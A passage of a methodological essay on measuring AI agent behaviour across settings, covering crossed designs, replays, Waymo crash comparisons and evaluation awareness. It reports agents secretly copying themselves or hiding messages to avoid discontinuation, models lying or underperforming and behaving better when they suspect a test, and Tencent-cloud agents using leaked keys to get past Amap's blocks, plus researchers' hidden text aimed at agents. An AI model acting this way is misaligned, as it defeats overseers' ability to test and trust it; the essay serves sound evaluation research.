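where *Y* is the outcome of one run. For agent B on the unmoderated forum, the expected rate is 10 + 4 + 7 + 3 = 24%. The overall mean is 10%, B is 4 points above it on average, and the unmoderated forum is 7 points above it. The last 3 points are this cell's interaction term. (The interaction effect of 12 combines the terms from all four cells.) Error is the variation that remains when the same agent meets the same setting again.

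If researchers run each combination only once, they can't separate interaction from error. An agent that does badly in one setting may be unsuited to it or may have had an unlucky run. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested three models in four scaffolds on the same 15 customer service tasks, once each. Changing the scaffold moved GPT-4o's score by up to 0.267, or four tasks, but the noise in a single trial was 0.133, or two tasks. The paper sensibly presents its results as estimates and doesn't test for significance.

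Estimating an interaction takes more data than estimating an average effect. With 100 independent posts in each cell of the forum example, the 95% interval would be about 8 ± 6 points for the agent effect and about 12 ± 11 points for the interaction. Estimating the interaction as precisely as 100 posts per cell estimate the agent effect would take 400 posts per cell.

The researcher also has to decide whether to treat the settings as fixed or random effects. They are fixed if the conclusions concern only these two forums, and random if the forums stand for a larger population. If they are random, extra posts from the same two forums hardly help. The gap between the agents was 2 points on one forum and 14 on the other. If these forums are a random sample, the 95% interval for the average gap runs from about −68 to 84 points, even if the researcher knows both gaps exactly. The same problem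 arises if the agents are a sample from a larger population.

### Persons and situations

Psychologists had a similar argument about people. In 1936, Kurt Lewin wrote that behaviour is a function of the person and the environment, or *B* = *f*(*P*, *E*). The function is unspecified, and a sum of separate contributions is only one possibility. In 1968, Walter Mischel argued that traits are poor predictors of behaviour in particular situations, with correlations rarely above about 0.3.

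This began the person–situation debate. Situationists pointed to experiments in which trivial circumstances seemed to change how people treat one another. For example, people seemed to be more helpful when they could smell cinnamon rolls. Critics questioned the experiments, or redefined traits to include the situations that bring them out. Under that definition, agent B can have a stable trait of breaking rules when nobody is moderating, even though its overall rate of rule-breaking changes from forum to forum.

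In a situationist experiment, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026, *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*) gave language models moral choices preceded by short stories about irrelevant events, such as a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant stories lowered the probability that Llama 3.2 3B would choose the rule-following action by over 30% on average, even in clear-cut cases such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run. But every kind of story lowered it for that model, including pleasant ones, so much of the drop probably came from the added text itself. GPT-4.1 was less sensitive, with no significant change in some tests. The effect of the situation therefore depended on the model, which is an interaction.

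The psychologist David Funder (2006) treated persons, situations and behaviours as a triad in which each part can be understood through the other two. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, adapted this idea to a language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Features inside the model stood in for the "person". The researchers found these with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate components. They picked one feature for each of the Big Five personality traits, strengthened or weakened it, and recorded what advice the model gave in various everyday situations.

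| Share of choices typical of a high scorer on the trait | Feature turned down | Unchanged | Feature turned up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 0.397 | 0.446 | 0.661 |
| Neuroticism | 0.102 | 0.212 | 0.441 |
| Openness | 0.516 | 0.521 | 0.544 |

Over 94% of the answers remained usable, so these shifts didn't come from the model breaking down. The same features also changed its performance on tests of social ability. For example, turning up extraversion improved expressive skill but worsened attention to detail.

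This is a real experiment on the "person" side, since the researchers changed one internal feature and nothing else. The evidence is good for extraversion and neuroticism, but the shift for openness is tiny. The scores are averages over all the situations, so they don't show whether a feature matters more in some situations than in others. This interaction is the part of the triad most relevant to separating an agent from its setting. The model also only gave advice, so the results may not tell us much about what it would do with tools of its own.

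### Does a bare model's answer predict what the agent does?

Many safety tests describe a scenario to a model without a scaffold and ask what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) argues that the answers are unlikely to represent how an agent built on the same model behaves. In one of its examples, a questionnaire tells the model that its company will retire it tomorrow and asks whether it would secretly copy itself. A deployed agent would instead receive a cheerful email about the new model in a stream of lunch plans, office gossip and a fire safety policy.

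Besides these differences in input, they point to three others. The agent composes its own actions, while the questionnaire usually offers a few options. It also gets feedback over many steps, and its scaffold gives it memory and prompts it to plan. As evidence, they cite a study by Andriushchenko and colleagues, in which models that usually refused harmful requests in chat often carried them out when placed in an agent scaffold.

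Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young acknowledge that their evidence is preliminary. Some of it concerns ability, such as models answering more questions correctly with tools, which doesn't show that the models' inclinations changed. A questionnaire could also rank models correctly even if it misjudged how often they misbehave. If every model misbehaved three times as often in a scaffold as its answers suggested, the answers would still identify the worst model. The ranking would be wrong only if scaffolds affected models differently enough to change their order. Testing for that requires crossing models with scaffolds.

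### Six models in four configurations

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) crossed six models with four settings on four safety benchmarks, scoring 60,112 responses. Each model answered the questions directly and in three scaffolds. ReAct lets the model reason and use simple tools in a loop. In the multi-agent scaffold, the same model criticises the first answer with a different prompt. Map-reduce splits the question into parts, answers each part in a separate call and combines the results.

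| Model | Safe responses, direct | Change with ReAct | Change with multi-agent | Change with map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (three benchmarks) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| Llama 4 | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |

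Among the five models with results on all four benchmarks, Llama 4 rose from last place to second under map-reduce, though only about a point separated second place from fourth. On the benchmark for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, map-reduce changed the average score by only 0.4 points, but Opus 4.6 lost 16.8 points and Llama 4 gained 18.8.

The scaffold accounted for 0.5% of the variance and the choice of benchmark for 15.1%. Lewontin's warning applies to both figures. Pooled over models and benchmarks, the share of safe responses was between 75.0% and 75.9% in three configurations and 68.6% with map-reduce. Each response is either safe or unsafe, so responses vary a lot under any scaffold, and a 7-point drop in one of four configurations accounts for only about half a percent of that variation. The drop still means one more unsafe response in every 14. For DeepSeek on TruthfulQA,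 a test of common misconceptions, the best and worst configurations differed by 47.5 points.

Missing answer options explain the map-reduce effect. Three of the benchmarks are multiple-choice, and when the scaffold divided a question, the calls that answered the parts rarely received the options. In a separate experiment, asking matched questions in open-ended form changed scores by about 5 to 20 points on most benchmarks, although the two forms were also scored differently. The loss is therefore poor evidence that the model became less honest, but an operator should still count it as an effect of the scaffold, since users would get the worse answers.

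Gringras discloses that Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models tested, was also the main model used to build the test software. Without Opus, the drop under map-reduce was smaller, at 5.6 points, but still clear. All the tests are benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice, so the study shows that a scaffold can change a model's answers. The difference between its answers and its actions could be larger.

### Ranking models when the scaffold varies

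Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, treated scaffolds as a random sample and asked how reliably agent benchmarks rank models. Reliability runs from 0 to 1 and is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between the things ranked. For models, it is

reliability = *M* ÷ (*M* + *MT* ÷ *t* + *MS* ÷ *s* + *E* ÷ (*t* × *s*))

where *M* is the variance from lasting differences between models, *MT* the variance from models suiting particular tasks, *MS* the variance from models suiting particular scaffolds and *E* the remaining variance. The benchmark has *t* tasks and *s* scaffolds. Adding tasks shrinks every term that contains *t* but leaves *MS* ÷ *s* unchanged. If *M* and *MS* are equal (an invented case), two scaffolds limit reliability to 1 ÷ 1.5, or 0.67, however many tasks there are. Eight scaffolds would raise the limit to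 0.89.

On nine benchmarks from a public leaderboard, the reliability of rankings was between 0.935 and 0.994 for complete systems, each a model in a particular scaffold, but between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models themselves. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the model figures by less than 0.1. A leaderboard can therefore help a buyer choose a product without reliably showing which model is better.

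Hardy and colleagues also estimated how similarly two scaffolds would rank the same models on the same tasks. The estimate was 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard and 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a set of web-browsing tasks. But each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and the 95% interval for the lower estimate runs from 0.004 to 0.577. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study by Ndzomga of 33 scaffolds on eight benchmarks, in which scaffolds changed the scores but the rankings stayed stable. How much a ranking depends on the scaffold probably varies from benchmark to benchmark.

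### Changing one feature of the setting

A crossed design with two whole forums shows that the forum matters, but not which of its features matter, because the forums may differ in their users and topics as well as in moderation. Järviniemi and colleagues separated the effects of such features in simulated workplaces. They built 11 environments in which a model could do something its users would disapprove of, such as hiding a message that recommended discontinuing the model. They then varied 12 factors independently and at random, including the date and whether humans would review the model's actions, and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models.

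The analysis gave each combination of model and environment its own baseline, so a model that misbehaves a lot everywhere didn't distort the estimated effect of a factor. The factors with the largest effects included giving the model a goal, creating a conflict between its goal and people's wishes, and explicitly discouraging actions that people would disapprove of. More capable models tended to be more sensitive to goal conflict, though models varied considerably. Some of these factors were lines in the model's standing instructions, which are part of the agent, so the study separates the model from its circumstances better than it separates the agent from its setting.

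Järviniemi and colleagues found almost no misbehaviour in their first environments, so they had to modify them until some appeared. Such changes could bias the results. Suppose a researcher threatens a model with replacement, adjusts the rest of the scenario until the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. Misbehaviour will probably fall even if the threat had no special effect, because the researcher selected the other details to work alongside it. The fall would look like evidence of self-preservation. To reduce this problem, the team tested their adjustments on randomly chosen combinations of factors and randomly chosen models.

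### Replaying recorded situations

If a researcher can't put agent B on the forum where A works, they can run a replay, giving B the messages A received and seeing what B does. The tools have to return their recorded results without carrying out any actions, or B might refund a customer a second time.

A replay works well for the first decision but can mislead after that. Suppose a forum user insults A, A answers calmly and the user apologises. In the replay, B answers the same insult with a threat, but the next recorded message is still the apology, which nobody would have written in reply to a threat. B will then seem calmer than it would have been in the quarrel its threat would have started. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young describe this kind of interaction as path-dependent, because what an agent does changes both its surroundings and its own memory.

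Small differences between the agents add up quickly. If B has a 90% chance of choosing an equivalent action at each step (an invented figure), only about 35% of replays will still match the record after ten steps. The replay also has to stop if B calls a tool that A never used, because the record has no result to return.

The researcher can instead restart B at each of A's decisions, supply the true history up to that point and record only B's next action. This keeps the other people's messages consistent with what came before. But the history contains A's replies, which B will read as its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite research in which models made more mistakes when their previous responses contained errors, so a careful agent may do worse than usual if it continues a careless agent's conversation.

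A's records also contain only the situations that A got into, so if B tends to start quarrels, those quarrels will be missing. Replaying A's records through B and B's through A shows how each agent handles the situations the other creates, much like a reciprocal transplant.

To study what happens after the first different action, the researcher needs someone or something to respond to B. A language model can play the other person, but the result then depends partly on how that model behaves. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, for example, Claude Haiku 4.5 played the customers and was also one of the models tested.

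Replaying A's records through A first helps, because agents often act differently when they meet the same situation twice. If A repeats its recorded action 80% of the time and B matches it 76% of the time (invented figures), B differs from the record only slightly more often than A does.

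## Comparing agents that met different situations

Crossed designs and replays are not always possible. Nobody can put a driverless taxi and a human driver through exactly the same traffic, and a company that has replaced its agent may no longer be able to run the old one. Researchers then have only the records each agent left from its own mix of tasks, users or roads.

In the invented figures below, an old agent handled mostly easy tasks and its replacement mostly hard ones.

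| Failed tasks (invented) | Easy | Hard | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old agent | 18 of 900 (2%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| New agent | 3 of 300 (1%) | 105 of 700 (15%) | 108 of 1,000 (10.8%) |

The new agent fails less often on both easy and hard tasks, but almost three times as often overall, because 70% of its tasks were hard. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The furniture shop's agent was another case, since it looked better than staff overall but did worse on both easy and hard complaints. More data wouldn't help. The 7-point gap between the totals has a 95% interval of about 4.7 to 9.3 points, so it easily passes a significance test even though it favors the agent that does worse on both kinds of task.

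A single agent can also seem to get better or worse over time because the mix of situations it handles changes. Trends in Anthropic's logs were hard to interpret for this reason, since the user base was growing.

### Giving both agents the same mix

The researcher starts by listing whatever could differ between the two sets of tasks and also affect whether an agent fails, such as difficulty, language, time of day or the customer's history. The people who send tasks to the agents usually know things that aren't in the logs, for example that staff kept legal threats away from the old agent.

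The next step is to measure these factors as they stood before the agent acted. Whoever rates a task's difficulty should see only the customer's first message. Otherwise a hard task that the new agent solved in two lines will look easy.

Standardisation then applies each agent's failure rates to one common mix:

standardised rate = share of easy tasks × failure rate on easy tasks + share of hard tasks × failure rate on hard tasks

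On the old agent's mix of tasks, the new agent would fail 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 15% = 2.4% of the time, compared with 3.8% for the old agent, though the result depends on which mix is used.

| Mix given to both agents (invented) | Old agent | New agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old agent's (90% easy) | 3.8% | 2.4% | −1.4 points |
| Both mixes combined (60% easy) | 9.2% | 6.6% | −2.6 points |
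| The new agent's (30% easy) | 14.6% | 10.8% | −3.8 points |

These are three different estimands, like the three for the shop's complaints. The last row shows what a company has gained on the tasks it now sends to the new agent.

Researchers can instead use matching, which pairs each task the new agent handled with a similar one the old agent handled and compares the outcomes. Exact matches are hard to find when there are many factors, so researchers often match on a propensity score, the estimated probability that a task with those characteristics went to the new agent. In the example, the score is 25% for easy tasks and 87.5% for hard ones. Individual tasks with the same score may differ, but groups matched on it should have a similar mix of the measured factors.

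Neither method works unless both agents met each kind of situation. If the old agent never received a legal threat, its records contain nothing to compare with how the new agent handled one. The researcher should then leave legal threats out of the comparison and say so.

The agents' tasks also overlap little: the old agent did only 100 hard tasks, so the 5-point difference on hard tasks has a margin of error of about 8 points either way. When the results are standardised to the old mix of tasks, the new agent's advantage is 1.4 ± 1.5 points. The researcher can therefore say that the totals are misleading, but can't yet be sure that the new agent is better.

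### How strong would a hidden factor have to be?

Standardising and matching adjust only for measured factors. Suppose the two agents are equally good at hard tasks, each failing on 10% of those with a complete order record and 20% of those without one. If all of the old agent's hard tasks lacked a complete record, and half of the new agent's did, their failure rates on hard tasks would be 20% and 15%, as in the table.

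Researchers can calculate how strong such a factor must be to explain a difference completely. One measure is the E-value, which Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding introduced in 2017. With *R* for the higher failure rate divided by the lower,

E-value = *R* + √(*R* × (*R* − 1))

For the hard tasks, *R* is 20 ÷ 15, or 1.33, and the E-value is 2. To explain the whole difference, a hidden factor would have to at least double the failure rate and be at least twice as common among the old agent's hard tasks as among the new agent's. A factor weaker in one respect would have to be stronger in the other. Whether such a factor is likely is a matter of judgement. Here, difficulty alone multiplies the failure rate by 10 or more, so a missed factor that doubles it is easy to imagine.

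### Factors the agent changed

Adjusting for everything in the records can remove the effect the researcher is looking for, because the agent itself may have changed some of what was recorded. Suppose, with invented figures, that two agents receive equally difficult complaints, and the old agent makes 40% of customers angry while the new one angers 10%. With either agent, 30% of chats with angry customers fail, compared with 5% of calm ones. Overall, 15% of the old agent's chats fail and 7.5% of the new one's, but adjusting for customer anger would make the two agents look equally good.

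old agent = 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%

new agent = 0.1 × 30% + 0.9 × 5% = 7.5%

The new agent halves the failure rate by not annoying people. A researcher who compared angry chats only with other angry chats, and calm chats only with other calm ones, would find no difference between the agents.

Comparing the agents among angry customers could even favour the worse agent. The new, more tactful agent may anger mainly customers with especially difficult problems, while the old agent also angers people with simple ones. The new agent would then fail more often among angry customers. Anger in the customer's first message is safe to adjust for, because neither agent had replied yet.

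### Waymo's cars and human drivers

Driverless cars are probably the best-documented case of agents and people meeting different situations. Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. It chooses where they go and kept them off motorways during the periods that the studies below cover.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano et al., 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo's own researchers, covered 56.7 million driverless miles and eleven types of crash. The largest reduction was in crashes between vehicles at intersections, where Waymo's rate of crashes with a reported injury was 96% lower than the human benchmark. That benchmark came from police-reported crashes and mileage in the same cities. Within each city, the researchers standardised the human crash rate to Waymo's mix of places by giving more weight to areas where Waymo drove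 more. They also increased the human figures to allow for unreported injury crashes.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, has since published a preprint with a simpler benchmark. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compared about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion human miles in the same urban areas. Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60% to 75%). That figure pools four cities, and Waymo drove more than half its miles in Phoenix. Readers can use the published rates to check whether Phoenix's large share affects the result.

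| City | Waymo miles (millions, approximate) | Waymo crashes | Human crashes per million miles | Crashes expected at the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 | 31 | 4.63 | 130.5 |
| San Francisco | 16.0 | 25 | 2.40 | 38.5 |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 | 6 | 4.01 | 20.7 |
| Austin | 0.6 | 2 | 3.48 | 1.9 |
| All | 49.9 | 64 | – | 191.6 |

Sixty-four crashes instead of 191.6 is a reduction of 67%, so the mix of cities makes almost no difference.

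The mix of streets within a city could matter more. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of the human ones, and Teoh and colleagues could not adjust for this because they had no mileage by speed limit. The choice of streets can greatly change the human benchmark. For San Francisco, Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes at 1.27 per million miles, and Kusano and colleagues put it at 8.02. By one national estimate, people fail to report about a third of injury crashes, but correcting for this would raise 1.27 only to about 1.9. Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the area each study covered and from weighting it towards the busy streets where Waymo drives. Waymo does better than even the lower benchmark.

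Neither study adjusted for the time of day. In another Waymo study, *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues note that human crash risk is higher at night, especially at weekends. If Waymo drives more at night than people do, the unadjusted benchmark understates the human crash risk at the hours Waymo drives, and Waymo's advantage is larger than it looks. The E-value for the 68% reduction is about 5.7, which few plausible hidden factors would reach. For San Francisco alone, where the reduction was 35%, it is only about 2.4.

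### Which crashes count

For most of this period, the US road safety regulator required companies to report any physical contact involving their automated cars, but people often don't report a dented bumper. Teoh and colleagues therefore read the companies' accounts and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They decided that a reasonable person would have reported 64 of the 372 Waymo crashes with nobody driving.

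This decision affects the result more than any other. Counting all 372 crashes would give Waymo about 7.4 per million miles, well above the human rate of 4.06. But Waymo would reach the expected 191.6 crashes only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 128 of the other 308, or 42%. Across all companies, the police were involved in 16% of the crashes the researchers excluded. Adding that share of the 308 would raise Waymo's total to about 113, still 41% below the expected number.

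The reporting of human drivers' crashes also varies by city. Streetsblog's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent reporting may explain the smaller reduction in San Francisco, and the rates in the preprint support this. Injury crashes make up 53% of human crashes in the San Francisco police data and 29% in Phoenix, probably because fewer minor crashes get reported in San Francisco. Waymo's injury crash rate is 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix, though these figures are based on about five and seven Waymo crashes.

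Even an apparently objective sign of severity, such as a tow, can mean different things for different agents. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found 791 crashes in which only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other party was. Companies tow a car that can't resume driving itself, however light the damage. When any tow counted as a sign of severity, reversing crashes seemed to make up ten times as large a share of driverless crashes as of human ones. When only the other party's tow counted, no driverless reversing crashes remained.

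Comparing injuries raises a similar problem, because about half of the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes were empty. Jang compared injuries in crashes that passed a severity threshold. Someone was hurt in 28% of the crashes involving driverless cars and 66% of those involving human-driven cars, but the driverless figure rose to 44% for cars with passengers. Empty cars therefore account for about 42% of the gap. Occupied cars may also differ in route, time and speed, so counting only those cars may introduce new differences.

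Whether to adjust for empty cars depends on the question. They should not count as evidence of careful driving, but they do reduce the number of people at risk in each crash. Teoh and colleagues point out that this benefit could disappear if robotaxis add traffic.

The 50 million miles are too few to compare death rates reliably. At the human rate, Waymo would have had about 1.1 fatal crashes on average over that distance, with about a one-in-three chance of having none. Waymo now reports about 271 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than its human benchmark, but these are the company's own calculations.

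### Criticism and replies

Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers* (2026) concluded in January that we don't know. It quoted Henry Liu, who found the numbers promising but said he had seen no unbiased, transparent analysis and did not have the raw data. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* replied that critics were ignoring the size of the difference, since Waymo's cars endanger people about 80% to 90% less often on a wide range of measures.

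Liu's complaint was fair when most of the evidence came from Waymo. The insurers' study addresses part of it, but still relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. A false mileage figure could explain the result only if Waymo had driven about a third of the miles it claims, which seems unlikely. A legal duty to report mileage would settle the matter and also allow comparisons for other companies.

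Those companies may do much worse. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (Chen and Shladover, 2024) compared Waymo and Cruise, which has since closed, with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, and Cruise had significantly more.

To include companies that publish no mileage, Jang compared the share of crashes of each type. Single-vehicle crashes made up 0.19 to 0.56 times as large a share for driverless cars as for human drivers, and crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up 0.23 to 0.46 times as large a share. Claude Sonnet 4.6 coded the crash types from the companies' descriptions. Jang calculated that, if the model never put other crashes in the turning category, it would have had to miss more than half of all turning crashes for coding errors alone to produce the turning-crash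 result. The shares can't show whether driverless cars or people crash more often, because a driver who avoided half of all crashes of every type would have the same shares as before.

Another objection is to using the average human driver as the benchmark. Average crash rates include drunk and distracted drivers, and Streetsblog considers that bar far too low. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom* describes two stricter standards: Waymo's model of a driver who is always attentive and never tired, and the "careful and competent" driver favoured by Phil Koopman, a researcher on self-driving safety. In January 2026 a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica. Koopman's standard considers whether the car was already driving cautiously enough for a chaotic school drop-off, as well as how fast it braked. The average driver is the right comparison for predicting the effect of replacing typical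 traffic with Waymo's cars. Police records don't show how many miles careful drivers cover, so nobody can calculate their crash rate from the same data.

### Counterfactual bots on YouTube

A video recommender never serves a random mix of users. If someone watches many highly partisan videos, the recommender may have led them to those videos, or they may have looked for them anyway. Hosseinmardi and colleagues separated these possibilities with programs that imitated real people (*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, 2023).

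For each real viewing history, several bots first watched the same videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same evidence about each bot's tastes. One bot then continued with the videos that the person had actually watched. The others, the counterfactual bots, ignored the person's later choices and followed a fixed rule for picking from YouTube's recommendations. The researchers then subtracted:

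part due to the user's choices = partisanship of the videos the person watched − partisanship of the videos the counterfactual bots watched

On average, the bots that followed only recommendations watched less partisan content than the people did, and the difference was largest for people who watched the most partisan content. In a second test, bots with partisan histories switched to moderate videos. The recommendations beside each video stopped reflecting the earlier viewing after about 30 videos, while the homepage changed more gradually. Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that viewing mostly reflects what people want, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating influence.

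This is good evidence against the idea that simply following recommendations leads people to more extreme videos, but weaker evidence about how people come to want such videos. Recommendations may have shaped the histories that the bots copied. Giving every bot the same history removes that earlier influence from the comparison, just as adjusting for anger hid the tactful agent's advantage. The bots' rule also differs from how people use recommendations. A person who picks the most partisan of twenty suggestions is responding to both their own taste and the list, and subtraction can't separate the two influences.

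The preprint appeared in 2023 and the journal version in 2024, so the findings describe the recommender as it was then. The researchers limit their conclusion to the period after YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

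## Checking whether a finding holds

Hosseinmardi and colleagues' finding applies to one version of YouTube's recommender, and most findings about agents have similar limits. Even a result from a fair comparison may not hold if the agent behaved differently under observation, if another reasonable analysis would have given a different answer, or if the agent has since changed.

### Behaviour under observation

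The Hawthorne effect is a change in people's behaviour that occurs because someone is watching them. The best-known example comes from experiments between 1924 and 1932 at the Hawthorne Works, a telephone equipment factory near Chicago. In the textbook version, workers produced more whenever researchers changed the lighting, even when they dimmed it, because the workers were responding to the attention.

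The original evidence for the Hawthorne effect, the idea that people change their behaviour because they are being studied, is poor. The economists Steven Levitt and John List recovered the data from the original lighting experiments and reported in 2011 that output had not risen with every change in lighting, as was widely believed. The researchers had changed the lights on Sundays, and output rose on Mondays whether or not the lights had changed. In a later experiment with five women who assembled relays, the researchers also changed how they paid the women and replaced two of them partway through. A 2014 review of 19 more recent studies, by Jim McCambridge and colleagues, concluded that taking part in research can change people's behaviour, but that little is certain about when or by how much.

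An AI agent can react to observation only if some sign of it reaches the agent's input. Silent request logging on a server can't affect the agent, but a customer called "Test User 7" might. Unobtrusive measures are records that people or agents leave without knowing that anyone will study them. Eugene Webb and colleagues collected examples in a 1966 book, including the wear on museum floor tiles as a sign of which exhibits were popular. The furniture shop's refund ledger would also be an unobtrusive measure.

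### Models that recognise a test

Many language models can tell a test from ordinary use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

A 2025 study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evidence that recognising a test changes what a model does. Special training reduced the rate of covert actions, such as lying to a user or secretly doing a task badly, from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 model and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. But the models' written reasoning often mentioned that the situation might be a test. When the researchers altered this reasoning, models acted covertly less often if they suspected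 a test and more often if they didn't. Some of the improvement may therefore not carry over to real use.

The problem persists in newer models. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, an early version of the model produced so many remarks about being tested that Apollo doubted it could learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

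*AI Behavioral Science* (2026), a framework paper, compares a model's recognition that it is being tested to demand effects, in which human participants guess what the experimenter wants and provide it. The paper adds that a model's training data may include descriptions of the classic experiments and the answers people expect. A researcher who gives an agent a well-known economic game may therefore be measuring partly its recall of the literature.

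Comparing test results with deployment logs can show that an agent behaves differently in the two settings, but not why. Suppose the shop's agent makes false delivery promises in 1% of test chats and 4% of live ones (invented figures). It may have recognised the tests, or live customers may ask harder questions. To tell which, the researcher can take the opening messages of several hundred live chats, replace the personal details and send them through the test system. If the agent makes false promises in about 4% of its first replies, as it did when it answered the same messages live, the original test questions were too easy. If the rate falls to 1%, something about the test system is changing the agent's behaviour. The researcher can then remove possible clues one at a time, such as round order numbers or a courier that always answers instantly.

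An agent that never mentions being tested may still have noticed, so searching its reasoning for the word "test" isn't enough.

### Questioning the agents on Tencent's cloud

Researchers who contact the agents they are watching can also lose the benefit of unobtrusive records. Between 28 September and 8 October 2026, agents running on Tencent's cloud tried more than 2,600 times to get information from Amap, a Chinese map service owned by Alibaba. They were trying to answer questions such as which entrance to a zoo most Amap users navigate to. When Amap blocked them, they tried workarounds, including access keys that other people had accidentally left in public code. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (*We found a Chinese fleet*, 2026) followed the agents through the public records of urlquery.net, a security-scanning site that the agents were using as a remote browser.

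The researchers published a preliminary report on 4 October, while the agents were still active, and soon found a message suggesting that some agents had read it. They then added text to the report, hidden from human readers, that offered agents a service to fetch web data. The researchers ran the service themselves with help from a Claude agent. According to TechRadar's *‘Thanks again for your help!’*, the text also falsely suggested that the service had already helped other agents. Messages began to arrive on 7 October.

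From then on, the researchers were part of the agents' setting. One agent thanked them for confirming a figure and wrote that its task was complete, so the end of that run doesn't show what the agent would have done without help. Most of the record isn't affected, because TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* counts 2,372 scans up to 4 October, but anything after that date could be a response to the preliminary report. The agents that wrote to the researchers may also have been unusual, since they had found the hidden text and wanted help.

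What the agents wrote about themselves is a set of claims to check against the records.

| What agents told the researchers or a reporter | What other evidence suggests |
|---|---|
| They were not coordinating with other agents | The researchers found no sign of real-time coordination |
| They had tried certain online services | This matched the researchers' observations |
| The task was to check a public map figure and involved nothing sensitive | The questions were harmless, but some agents used other people's keys |
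| The model was Claude | The agents' code didn't look like Claude's |

The last claim came up repeatedly. The researchers invited Dylan Freedman of the New York Times to send questions, and an agent told him it was a single assistant, Claude, answering a factual question for a user. Infobae's *Agentes de IA chinos se unieron al grupo de agentes de IA* (2026) reprints his account in Spanish.

To test the claim that the agents were Claude, the researchers asked 12 models to write programs under similar restrictions and compared the results with 426 of the agents' programs. Exame's *'Eu sou o Claude'* (2026) reports that none of the agents' programs used capital letters in the line that declares a web page's format, whereas versions of Claude did so 79% to 97% of the time. About two-thirds of the agents' programs fitted on one line, compared with 3% to 10% of Claude's. This is fairly good evidence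 that the agents were not Claude, although different instructions can also change how a model writes code.

The agents may have identified as Claude Code because their scaffold contained instructions to do so, or because the model had learned the name from text that Claude had written, so they weren't necessarily lying. When the researchers asked Tencent's Hy3 model who it was, without a system prompt, it identified itself as Claude in 29 of 36 tests. It never did so in 12 tests in Chinese.

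Outside evidence can mislead too. A proxy in the agents' traffic had a name beginning with "hy", and Tom's Hardware's *AI agent fleet likely from Chinese firm Tencent pulled data* reported that the agents were probably using Tencent's Hy models. Tencent later said it had been using the agents to evaluate other companies' models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Tencent says AI agents showed unintended browsing behaviour* (2026). The proxy's name is compatible with Tencent's statement, because it can identify the system an agent runs on but not the model inside it. However, Tencent is an interested party, and its statement doesn't name the models.

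The agents said they wanted to answer the question accurately. Their behavior fits that explanation, but it would also fit a general tendency to get around barriers. TechRadar points out that only Amap displayed the data the agents had to find, and Amap blocked their tools, so breaking the rules was close to the only way to get a correct answer. They could still have reported that they couldn't find the data. Giving the same agents a similar task with a permitted but slower route would show whether they use exposed keys even when they don't need them.

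### Do agents on Moltbook respond to votes?

A finding can depend on how the data are analysed. In a project published in 2018, 29 research teams used the same records to test whether football referees gave more red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect and nine didn't.

Two studies of Moltbook also reached different conclusions about votes. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents respond strongly to social rewards, posting more after a post gets many upvotes, but *Form Without Function* found that votes on the forum carry little signal. The studies cover largely overlapping periods and more than a million posts each, so their findings probably differ because they measured different things.

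For each agent, Feng and colleagues found the post with the most net upvotes and calculated

output shift ratio = posts made after the top-voted post ÷ all the agent's posts

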